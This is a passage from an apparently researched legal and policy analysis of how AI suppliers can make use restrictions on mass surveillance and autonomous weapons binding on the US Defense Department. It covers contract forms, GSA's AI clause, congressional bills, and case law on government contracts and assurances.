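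Frequent releases undermine this test unless the contract accounts for them. A model exactly as error-prone as the crews would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the supplier delivered and tested a new model of that standard every month for a year, the chance that at least one of the 12 would pass would be about 46 per cent. The contract should therefore count a pass only for the model that passed, and require a second, fresh set of trials before the restriction ends. Neither the supplier's sales staff nor the officers who want the weapon should choose the scenarios.

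The parties may disagree about a test's result, and the contract has to provide for that. If a restriction continues until both sides agree to lift it, the supplier can keep it in place by refusing to look at good evidence, and if it lapses on a fixed date unless both agree to renew it, the Department can end it by waiting. The two bans can have different defaults. The surveillance ban could continue until Congress legislates on surveillance, since better models make that danger worse. The weapons ban could lapse after two years unless the tests show that the model is still less accurate than the crews. The requirement for a human decision about each person could continue for as long as the parties want a soldier to be able to refuse.

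OpenAI expects to discuss new capabilities in a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Department officials. Such a group could design the trials and hear about problems early. But OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue, and if a restriction depends on dialogue alone, the stronger side can change it at any time.

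## Choosing the legal form of the commitment

Even a well-worded limit protects nobody until someone with the power to make the promise adopts it. The supplier's position also depends heavily on the form the promise takes. A spokesman could post the sentence "the Department will not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans" on social media, a secretary could put it in a directive, a contracting officer could sign a contract containing it, or Congress could enact it. The table shows the supplier's usual position in the United States, though particular agreements vary.

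| Form | Who can give it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it, and how fast | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Any official | Nobody in court; critics can embarrass the speaker | The speaker, in minutes | Yes |
| Department policy | The secretary or deputy secretary | Superiors and inspectors inside the Department | The Department, in weeks or months | Usually |
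| Usage policy accepted by a prime contractor | The prime contractor | The developer, against the prime contractor | The two companies, in days | The general policy, but often not the government version |
| Negotiated clause in a direct contract | An authorised contracting or agreements officer | The supplier | Both parties, in days if they agree | Rarely, without a leak or a records request |
| Software licence | The supplier writes it and an authorised officer accepts it | The supplier | The supplier for minor changes, both parties for material ones | The standard version |
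| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | Courts, inspectors and Congress | Congress, in months or years | Yes, apart from classified annexes |
| Agreement between states | The governments | The other government | Both governments, or one by withdrawing | Usually |

### Statements and directives

In February 2026 the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)". He added that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to The Independent's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. The post states what the Department wanted at the time and makes no promise about the future, although it sounds like the assurance Anthropic was asking for. The words "which is illegal" also suggest that Parnell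 meant only surveillance the law already forbids, whereas Amodei's main worry was the lawful analysis of purchased records. The post still has some value because members of Congress can quote it to later officials.

A directive is firmer because it is an order to staff. Directive 3000.09 covers every weapon within its scope, regardless of who supplied the software, and an officer is more likely to have read it than to have seen a supplier's contract. But a supplier can't normally sue over a breach of a directive, and the Department can rewrite one without asking anyone outside the government.

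### Who can sign for the government

A customer of a private business can usually rely on a manager who appears to have authority, but the Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. Idaho farmers had asked a federal insurer's local agents whether their wheat qualified for cover. The agents said yes, although a published regulation excluded most of the crop because the farmers had reseeded it on land where winter wheat had failed. Drought destroyed the wheat, the insurer refused to pay, and the Court ruled for the insurer.

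For ordinary contracts, the official with authority is usually a contracting officer, who holds a written warrant that often sets a spending limit. Amodei and Michael could have agreed on wording by email, but Anthropic would still have needed an authorised signature. An analyst who clicks "I agree" on a website normally has no authority to bind the government. A supplier should therefore ask to see the signatory's authority and put every promise it relies on into the signed document. The Department's promise to OpenAI about its intelligence agencies, for example, is worth much more if it is in the contract than if an official only made it in a meeting.

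### Licences and negotiated agreements

US agencies normally buy commercial software on the seller's own licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that the government typically gets only the rights that the seller's standard licence gives other customers, as far as federal law allows. This helps AI developers because a usage policy in the licence can enter the contract without separate negotiation.

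Federal law overrides some licence terms. For instance, the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, so they may not promise to cover a seller's unlimited future losses. A ban on mass surveillance commits no money, so the Act does not forbid it. The procurement rules are a larger obstacle, because they let officials turn down a licence that does not meet the government's needs. In a memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth in effect told officials that a licence with use restrictions does not meet those needs.

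Another part of the same contract can override even an accepted licence. When documents in a standard commercial contract conflict, the schedule that describes what the government is buying takes precedence over the software licence. A supplier that cares about a restriction should therefore write it into the schedule. It should also settle the restriction before the sale, because the standard terms of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, prevent a seller from materially changing its licence afterwards unless the government signs the change. This rule addresses one of the Department's complaints about usage policies, that a company could tighten them in the middle of a war.

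The Department can also avoid most of these rules. Congress allows it to pay for research and prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, such as OpenAI's 2025 award, which are not ordinary procurement contracts. The parties can write their own terms on intellectual property and permitted uses, so a supplier can propose a ban that no standard form contains, and the Department can propose "all lawful uses". The standard procedure for contract disputes doesn't apply, so the parties need to write their own.

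A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. The supplier then has to make sure the restriction carries over, because by that time the Department may depend far more on the model or may have found a substitute.

### Limits agreed with a prime contractor

Much of the Department's use of Claude went through Palantir and other partners. If a developer's only contract is with the prime contractor, its usage policy binds the prime contractor. Whether it also binds the Department depends on what the Department signed. If the prime contract allows any lawful use and doesn't mention the developer's policy, an official who uses the model for surveillance may not have broken any promise. The developer can complain to the prime contractor, which has to choose between its supplier and its largest customer.

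Subcontractors generally cannot sue the government over a prime contract, because they are not parties to it, but they can sometimes sue for copyright infringement instead. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), a German company had sold 3D graphics software to the Navy through a reseller. The Navy copied the program onto hundreds of thousands of computers and failed to track how many people were using it, as required. The Federal Circuit held the Navy liable for infringement even though the company had no written contract with the Navy. The company was awarded about $154,000, a small fraction of what it had sought.

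An AI developer probably could not use this route to enforce a ban on surveillance. The Navy infringed by making copies without meeting a condition of its permission to copy, whereas an agency that puts a forbidden question to a lawfully installed model makes no unauthorised copy. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), another appeals court held that *World of Warcraft* players who broke the game's ban on automated play had breached their contract but had not infringed copyright, because playing with a bot violated none of the rights that copyright protects. A forbidden use of Claude seems closer to playing with a bot than to the Navy's copying. The law is also unsettled on how far copyright protects a model's weights.

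The surest remedy is a direct contract between the developer and the agency. If that is impossible, the developer can require the prime contractor to include the restriction in its government contract and to name the developer as entitled to enforce it. Courts demand clear wording before they let an outsider enforce a government contract, so a general reference to "applicable supplier terms" is unlikely to be enough.

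The gap also causes trouble in the other direction. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a clause GSA proposed in March 2026, the company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with every government requirement. But its only agreement with that supplier was a set of click-through terms it could not negotiate.

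### GSA's clause from March to October

GSA runs the Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts that federal agencies can order from. GSA first circulated a draft AI clause for its contracts in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The version that alarmed suppliers came out on 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic.

Under that draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the seller would grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system throughout the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". GSA also declared the clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first among the contract documents. The draft stated that the clause would prevail over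 any conflicting policy or commercial agreement, so a usage policy like Anthropic's would have had no force in such a contract.

Under an exception to the ban on refusals, sellers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interpreted the ban as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running. A developer that had trained its limits into the model could therefore have kept them, while one that used filters might have had to turn them off. This is strange for a government worried about unpredictable refusals, because engineers can describe and adjust a filter much more easily than a trained behavior.

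A provision near the end of the March draft also let an agency and a seller agree to revise certain paragraphs, including the one on the licence, for an individual order. An agency willing to accept a ban on surveillance could still have done so, one order at a time.

Wiley pointed out that the draft did not mention sellers' standard commercial terms. After industry objections, GSA extended the comment period from 20 March to 3 April and left the clause out of its planned Schedule update.

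On 17 June GSA published a much narrower text. The licence was now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. Venable's list of the government's rights under the new licence omits the ban on policy-based refusals, so GSA seems to have dropped the ban as well. The seller would keep ownership of its model and would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

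A licence limited to stated purposes can restrict use without listing forbidden uses. If an order is for summarising benefit claims, the licence does not cover ranking likely protesters, but an order for "AI support to agency missions" covers almost everything the agency does. The protection therefore depends on how an official describes the purchase, and Venable advised AI providers to watch the breadth of each order.

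Comments closed on 3 August. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted further changes. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formally amending them. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the text remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. Will's account of the changes since June does not mention a return to "any lawful Government purpose", which suggests that the narrower licence survived.

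The final clause still overrides a seller's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer selling through GSA therefore cannot rely on the usage policy on its website and has to get its limits written into the order. The final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller fixed a performance problem.

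Civil liberties groups worried instead about the conditions the government places on suppliers. GSA had removed most of its demands for "unbiased AI principles" but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, that officials might use that phrase to reject suppliers over content they chose to call ideological.

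GSA's clause applies to contracts made through GSA, while the Department's direct agreements for classified networks follow Hegseth's instructions. Anthropic could therefore face a licence limited to stated purposes when it sells to a civilian agency and a demand for all lawful uses when it sells to the military.

### What Congress has done about the two uses

Before 2026, Congress mostly told the Department to study AI and organise its oversight. According to LawAI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Department to create a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard way to assess its models. Neither provision prohibits mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

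Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the government's break with Anthropic. Her bill would prohibit the Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance (Office of Senator Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common Sense Guardrails on DoD AI Use*, 2026). It would also require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills and reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for the president. In June she told reporters that she expected the starting text of the Senate's defence bill to include the limits, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

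The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 10 June. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) says the bill included Senator Slotkin's act and ensured that "AI cannot be used to spy on the American people". Slotkin still voted against the bill. The committee also adopted a measure from Senator Mark Kelly to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

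Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, was less enthusiastic, finding that the bill emphasised human judgment but largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The two accounts are compatible, because a commander who sends out drones under a general order has arguably exercised ultimate authority even though nobody approves the individual strikes. The Senate bill may therefore do more about surveillance than about the weapons Anthropic had in mind.

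The House was less willing to set limits. Its Armed Services Committee approved a bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft had failed to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons.

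An amendment proposed by Representative Valerie Foushee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) listed both disputed uses among the risks of advanced AI. On surveillance, it referred to activities that "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". Agencies argue that buying data does not implicate the Fourth Amendment, so even this wording might not have covered such purchases, the practice that worried Amodei.

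By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had not got beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, put forward a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its research title has sections on autonomy for unmanned ships and data security for AI systems, but none of the section headings in that title mentions a limit on either disputed use. Such limits could be elsewhere in the bill, which also covers weapons purchases, forests and water projects. *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026)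 still described it as a bill on 9 December, so neither limit was yet law.

### Statute or contract

A statute could restrict every model the Department uses, including those it builds itself or downloads for free, whereas a contract restricts only one supplier's model. A statute would also tighten the existing agreements with xAI, Google, Nvidia and the others without renegotiation, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful. The terms would change most for the suppliers that accepted the fewest limits. Because a statute binds competitors equally, no company would lose a sale by respecting it.

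A statute can also subject the officials who control spending to penalties that a supplier cannot write into a contract. If Congress bars spending on a certain kind of surveillance, an official who spends money on it violates the Antideficiency Act and may face discipline or, if the violation is deliberate, prosecution.

But statutes take time. Nearly nine months after Slotkin introduced her bill, its limits were still not law, while OpenAI and the Department added two sentences on surveillance to their agreement in three days. A law that restricts the executive also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and this president ordered agencies to drop a supplier over these same limits. The annual defence bill is the best chance because presidents are reluctant to block it, although Donald Trump vetoed the one for fiscal 2021 and Congress overrode him. Getting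 limits into such a bill requires compromise, and a weak statute could officially approve conduct that a good contract would have prevented.

The people a statute protects may also be unable to enforce it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because the challengers could not show that interception was "certainly impending". Citizens ranked in secret by a model would have the same difficulty. A good statute would therefore need regular reports to Congress and inspectors with access to the records. A supplier can sue over its own contract without proving that the government watched anyone in particular, but it still has to find out about the breach.

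The right balance between statute and contract differs for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The objection to mass surveillance depends little on which supplier's model is used, and the people it threatens take no part in contract negotiations, so the limit on it belongs in a statute as soon as Congress will pass one. The reliability of an autonomous weapon changes with every model, and the developer often knows most about how its model fails. Congress could set the basic rule on human control and leave the tests for each model to contracts, which the parties can update faster.

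A developer negotiating now can't wait for either. It needs a clause in a contract that the Department itself has signed, and it can support a statute at the same time.

### Agreements between states and the European gap

Nuclear suppliers obtain peaceful-use assurances through agreements between governments. An AI company cannot sign such an agreement, and when it sells to its own government there is no second state to receive the promise. These agreements are more useful for exports. The United States already requires governments that buy its weapons to use them only for agreed purposes and not to pass them on without its consent. It could ask the same of an ally that buys an American model for its army. The ally would owe that promise to Washington, which might choose not to enforce it for reasons unrelated to the developer.

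Existing international commitments on military AI are mostly political. In 2023, the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others closely, gives European developers less help than they might expect. It does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by private companies or armies. Its stated reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for military force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes national defence.

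The word "exclusively" limits the gap. If an army lends its face recognition system to the police for a football final, the act applies to that use, and it tightly restricts live face recognition by police in public places. A general-purpose model also remains subject to the act when its developer sells it to hospitals and banks. But the act does not restrict what a defence ministry does with its own copy for defence. National law and human rights treaties still apply there, though they contain little about particular models. A European developer that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons has to get the ministry to agree to this by contract, or persuade its national parliament to legislate.

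## Judging how firmly a government is bound

If a hospital promises a developer that it will not use a model to rank its patients, and then does so, the developer can ask a judge to order it to stop. A national government that breaks such a promise can sometimes change the law in its own favour, withhold the evidence as a military secret and compel the developer to keep supplying it, none of which a hospital can do. Courts still treat a government's contracts as valid and often make it pay for breaking them, but they also apply special rules that protect its freedom to govern.

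Such rules exist for a good reason. Voters elect a government to respond to events, and an administration that could sign away that power would also bind its successors. But when a government breaks a promise under these rules, whoever relied on the promise bears the loss.

### General laws that excuse a breach

In 1920 a buyer named Horowitz was waiting for silk that the US government had sold him and was supposed to ship promptly. The Railroad Administration, another government body, had embargoed freight shipments of silk, so the delivery came late and Horowitz lost his chance to resell at a profit. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim, holding that the United States as a contractor is not liable for obstructions caused by its "public and general acts as a sovereign". The rule gives the government the same excuse a private seller would have had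 if the embargo had held up its shipment.

For an AI supplier, it matters whether a new law requires the forbidden use or merely permits it. If the Department has promised not to analyse Americans' purchased location data and Congress then declares such analysis lawful, the Department can still keep its promise, so the new law gives it no excuse. If Congress instead ordered every defence agency to run the analysis with the best model available, the Department would have a much better defence for breaking its promise. A directive the secretary wrote to escape one supplier's clause would probably not count as a general act, though one that covered every weapon in the armed forces might.

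### Promises about the government's own powers

During the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations with government-insured deposits failed. To limit the government's losses, regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could record the amount by which a failed institution's debts exceeded its assets as an asset called goodwill, and count it towards their required capital. Congress ended the arrangement in 1989. According to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, some buyers then had to raise huge amounts of new capital, and many failed.

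Three of them sued for breach of contract. The government's defences included the unmistakability doctrine, under which a court will not find that a government has given up a sovereign power unless the contract says so unmistakably. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) ruled against the government seven to two, but the majority split into three opinions. Justice Souter reasoned that the buyers wanted compensation for the new law, not an exemption from it. A promise to bear the cost of a legal change leaves Congress free to make the change, so it needs no special wording. Justice Scalia thought the doctrine did apply but that the promise was clear enough to satisfy it.

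Souter also rejected the defense that had defeated Horowitz's claim. Like a private company, the government had to show that the change in the law was contrary to a basic assumption of the contract. It could hardly show this, because the contract was largely about who would bear the risk of such a change.

A supplier can draft for both opinions by adding two sentences to a use restriction:

> The Department accepts this restriction even where the law permits the restricted use. If a later law or policy causes a breach, the Department will compensate the supplier up to the amount stated in this agreement.

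The first sentence makes the promise unmistakable, and the second allocates the risk. The signatory may need express authority to accept such a limit, because the government's lawyers in *Winstar* argued that an ordinary power to make contracts was not enough.

Contracts also contain an implied duty of good faith. In a later savings and loan case, the Federal Circuit affirmed damages because Congress had taken away tax benefits the government had promised the buyers. If the Department rewrote Directive 3000.09 specifically to make OpenAI's weapons clause meaningless, OpenAI could make a similar argument. Its case would be weaker if the Department loosened the directive for all its suppliers, for reasons unrelated to the contract.

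### Ending the contract without a breach

The government can often end a contract without breaking it, even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. This right, called termination for convenience, is in nearly every ordinary federal procurement contract and grew out of the need to cancel war orders when a war ended. The government pays for completed work, a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding down, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. If a $50 million contract is 40 per cent complete, the supplier gets roughly $20 million plus its closing costs. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read the right into a contract that did not mention it, because the regulations required the contract to include it.

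A supplier can challenge a termination made in bad faith, but judges presume that officials act honestly and demand strong proof to the contrary. The parties to an "other transaction" agreement can negotiate different termination terms.

Because the Department can terminate the agreement, a restriction lasts only as long as the Department wants that supplier's model more than it dislikes the restriction. A supplier with a two-year agreement may still have to defend the same clause every few months. Termination does not excuse a forbidden search that officials have already made.

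### Money instead of an order

The Tucker Act of 1887 allows suppliers to bring contract claims against the United States. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has very little power to order an agency to do something or stop doing it. Suppliers sometimes ask a district court for such an order instead, but those courts generally refuse if the claim is essentially about a contract.

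In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic won injunctive relief from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but it relied on the Constitution and on statutes governing what agencies may do. Anthropic did not ask the court to hold the Department to a use restriction, and the court noted that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor.

Damages are meant to compensate the injured party for its losses. If the Department breached its contract by ranking 500,000 residents on their likelihood of attending a protest, the developer might have no measurable loss. Some customers might leave, but the developer would have to prove why they left. The residents would normally get nothing, because they are not parties to the contract.

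The parties could agree in advance on a sum for each breach. Courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, and reject it if it is a penalty. Under the Antideficiency Act, the Department would also need money available for the payment. Even a fixed sum might deter very little, because a payment of $5 million, though large for a small developer, is about 0.0005% of a defence budget of around a trillion dollars.

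### Intellectual property

Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code largely prevents a developer from stopping government misuse by withdrawing its licence and suing for infringement. If the government uses a patented invention or copies a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can claim compensation from the United States but cannot get an order to stop. The same applies when a contractor does so with the government's authorisation and consent, and the owner cannot sue the contractor instead. Bitmanagement sued over the Navy's copies under this section, so it could win only money.

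Officials can use the section as a threat. In October 2001, after someone sent anthrax through the post, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, wanted a large stock of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for which Bayer held the patent. Thompson raised the possibility of buying generic copies, and Bayer cut its price from about $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, which may protect a model's weights better than patents or copyright do. A developer whose secrets the government took could still seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's secret pesticide data could be a taking of property if the company had submitted the data while a statute guaranteed its confidentiality. The assurance therefore helped Monsanto claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

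### Evidence that a court may not hear

A supplier might have a valid claim and still be unable to prove it. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers. The work fell behind schedule, and in January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies said the government had caused the delay by withholding its knowledge of stealth technology. The government replied that a trial on that point would expose military secrets.

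In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously decided that when secrecy prevents judges from ruling on a plausible defence, they should leave the parties where they stood when the case began. The Navy could not recover the $1.35 billion it sought, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they claimed.

That result was tolerable in a dispute about money, because each side lost something, but it would be much worse for an AI supplier. The supplier would need prompts and results from a classified network to prove that an agency had ranked protesters. If the government persuaded the judge that these were state secrets, the case could end there and the agency would keep its ranking.

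A supplier can plan for this by agreeing with the Department, before signing, on someone with a security clearance, such as a retired judge, who may examine the evidence and decide whether a breach has occurred. Agencies are wary of letting outsiders make final decisions, so the Department might accept the finding only as grounds for ending the contract. The supplier would still get a decision on the alleged breach, which a court might not be able to give.

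### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government may also be able to order a company to supply it. Hegseth threatened to do this to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but never did. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act.

The government regularly uses the power to put its orders ahead of a company's other work. With an AI company, this would give officials faster access to the same product that everyone else buys. The other power goes much further, because it allows the president to require a company to accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have seldom used it since, so courts have rarely had to decide how far it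 reaches.

Whether the act could remove use restrictions depends partly on how the product is defined. The government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms, since its weights do not change. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that the government was demanding something the company does not sell to anyone. The regulations offer support for both positions, since a company may normally reject a priority order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

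Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government, but he quoted another lawyer's view that neither side had "a slam dunk". An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* pointed out that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. That is a reason for judges to be cautious, but it does not prove that Congress withheld the power.

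Forcing a company to retrain its model would be harder to justify, because the retrained model would look much more like a new product. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could then argue under the First Amendment that its training choices express values and that the order would force it to express different ones. Courts have not settled that question.

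The act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without serious disruption to the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The test applies to controls on general distribution in the civilian market, so it might not protect a single company facing a single order. If it did apply, Anthropic could argue that copying a model takes nothing from other customers. The government would have a better case for the chips that run the model, because they are scarce.

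The act no longer lets the government requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would also confine the Title I priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would be modest, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap law became final in early September. Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times, so a supplier should not count on a lapse.

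If the Department had signed a use restriction and then ordered the same model without it, the supplier could argue that the order was a breach, because an order aimed at one company is not much like a general embargo on silk. But disobeying an order under the act can be a crime, so the supplier would probably have to comply under protest while asking a court to suspend the order.

### The English rule

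An English court went further than *Horowitz* in *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921). During the First World War, the owners of a Swedish steamship wanted to trade with Britain but feared that the British authorities would detain the ship. The British legation in Stockholm promised that the ship could leave if it brought enough approved goods. The authorities later refused to let it go, and the owners sold it and sued.

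Mr Justice Rowlatt accepted that the government could bind itself by a commercial contract. But he held that this promise was only a statement of what it intended to do, because a government cannot use a contract to restrict its future actions on matters affecting the welfare of the state. The owners therefore got no damages. Under *Winstar*, by contrast, the US government can remain free to act and still have to pay damages.

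Later judges and scholars have criticised the ruling, and its scope remains uncertain. A British contract to buy an AI model is plainly commercial, yet a clause forbidding the army to let the model choose targets concerns the conduct of war. The supplier would do better to word the clause as a limit on what it is selling, with a price for any use outside that limit, than as a general promise about how Britain will fight. Even if the clause is binding, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents courts from ordering the Crown to perform a contract. They can declare the Crown in breach and award damages.

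### Mobil Oil and the lost drilling rights

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000) shows what a supplier can expect when it wins a suit against the government. In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid the government about $156 million for leases off the North Carolina coast. The leases gave the companies only a chance to obtain permission to drill under existing procedures, which required the Interior Department to approve a satisfactory exploration plan within 30 days.

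The companies submitted their plan on 20 August 1990. Two days earlier, the new Outer Banks Protection Act had barred the department from approving any such plan for at least 13 months and required a new panel to study the environmental effects. The department wrote that the plan was "approvable in all respects" but that it could not approve it. The delay lasted at least four years. North Carolina also objected to the project, and the commerce secretary refused to override the objection, relying largely on the panel's findings.

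The case depended on which laws the leases had incorporated. The leases were subject to existing statutes and regulations, to future regulations under two named statutes, and to "all other applicable" statutes and regulations. Because the leases listed the future rules that would apply, the Court read that phrase as covering only rules that already existed. Justice Breyer wrote that the companies would otherwise have paid $156 million "to buy next to nothing".

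This reasoning gives OpenAI only limited support for its claim that its agreement locks in today's rules. The published passages refer to "applicable law" without listing any future rules that would apply, so a judge could not draw the same contrast between listed and unlisted rules. OpenAI could still cite Breyer's broader point that a promise means little if the party making it can change it at will.

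The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the government had broken an essential promise and had to return the money. It did not matter that North Carolina's objection might have stopped the drilling anyway, because the companies wanted their payments back rather than the profits they might have made. Breyer compared them to someone who pays for a lottery ticket, never receives it, and can get a refund without proving that it would have won. Justice Stevens agreed that there was a breach but thought a full refund excessive.

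The government had not contested the trial court's rejection of the sovereign acts defence, so the case does not show how that defence would fare under a better-designed law. On remand, the Federal Circuit affirmed awards of $78,257,565 to Mobil and $78,242,368.59 to Marathon, which returned their original payments, less about $13,000 in Marathon's case. Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1981, so the refunds had little more than half the purchasing power of the original payments.

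A refund still came close to undoing the transaction, because the companies had paid the government for a chance to drill, the government had taken that chance away, and nobody had drilled. In an AI sale, the government pays the supplier, so if it misuses the model, there may be no payment for it to return. The supplier might claim the extra value of an unrestricted licence, but then the government would just be paying late for the prohibited use. Paying the developer also would not bring back someone a drone had killed, or erase what officials had learned from a list of protesters.

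### Promises that extradition courts have tested

Judges in extradition and deportation cases regularly have to decide whether a foreign government will keep its word. Before handing over a suspect, a state may need an assurance that the receiving state will not execute or torture him. Some of these promises have worked well, largely because a breach would be easy to see.

In the 1980s Britain was holding Jens Soering, a German student whom Virginia wanted to try for murdering his girlfriend's parents. The local prosecutor promised only to tell the sentencing judge that Britain did not want a death sentence. The European Court of Human Rights found this promise inadequate in 1989. Britain sent Soering to Virginia after the US authorities agreed that he would not face a capital charge, and he received two life sentences.

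Breaking the second promise in secret would have been almost impossible. Charges and sentences are public, and years of appeals usually come before an execution, so Britain would have had time to object. The United States also had a strong interest in keeping its word, because an execution would have made other countries reluctant to extradite suspects.

Torture is much easier to conceal. In December 2001 Sweden expelled two Egyptian asylum seekers, Ahmed Agiza and Mohammed Alzery, after Egypt had promised in writing to treat them humanely and give them fair trials. American agents flew them to Cairo. Swedish diplomats first visited them about five weeks later, with prison officials present. Both men said Egyptian officials had tortured them. In 2005 the UN Committee against Torture ruled that Sweden should not have sent Agiza, noting that the assurances had no mechanism for enforcement.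 The UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar conclusion about Alzery the following year.

During the first visit, Agiza complained of ill-treatment, but the Swedish government left his complaint out of the report it gave the UN committee. Sweden had relied on Egypt's promise, so it had a reason not to discover that Egypt had broken it. An AI supplier that has defended a sale by citing a clause has a similar reason not to look hard for breaches.

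### The eleven factors in Othman

The European Court of Human Rights' *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* (2012) listed what judges should consider when weighing a government's assurances. Britain wanted to deport Omar Othman, a cleric it regarded as a threat to national security, to Jordan, which had promised not to mistreat him. The judges accepted that promise, although torture was common in Jordanian custody, but they blocked the deportation because Jordanian courts might convict him on evidence obtained by torturing other people. Britain and Jordan then signed a treaty dealing with such evidence. Othman returned in July 2013, and a Jordanian court acquitted him the next year.

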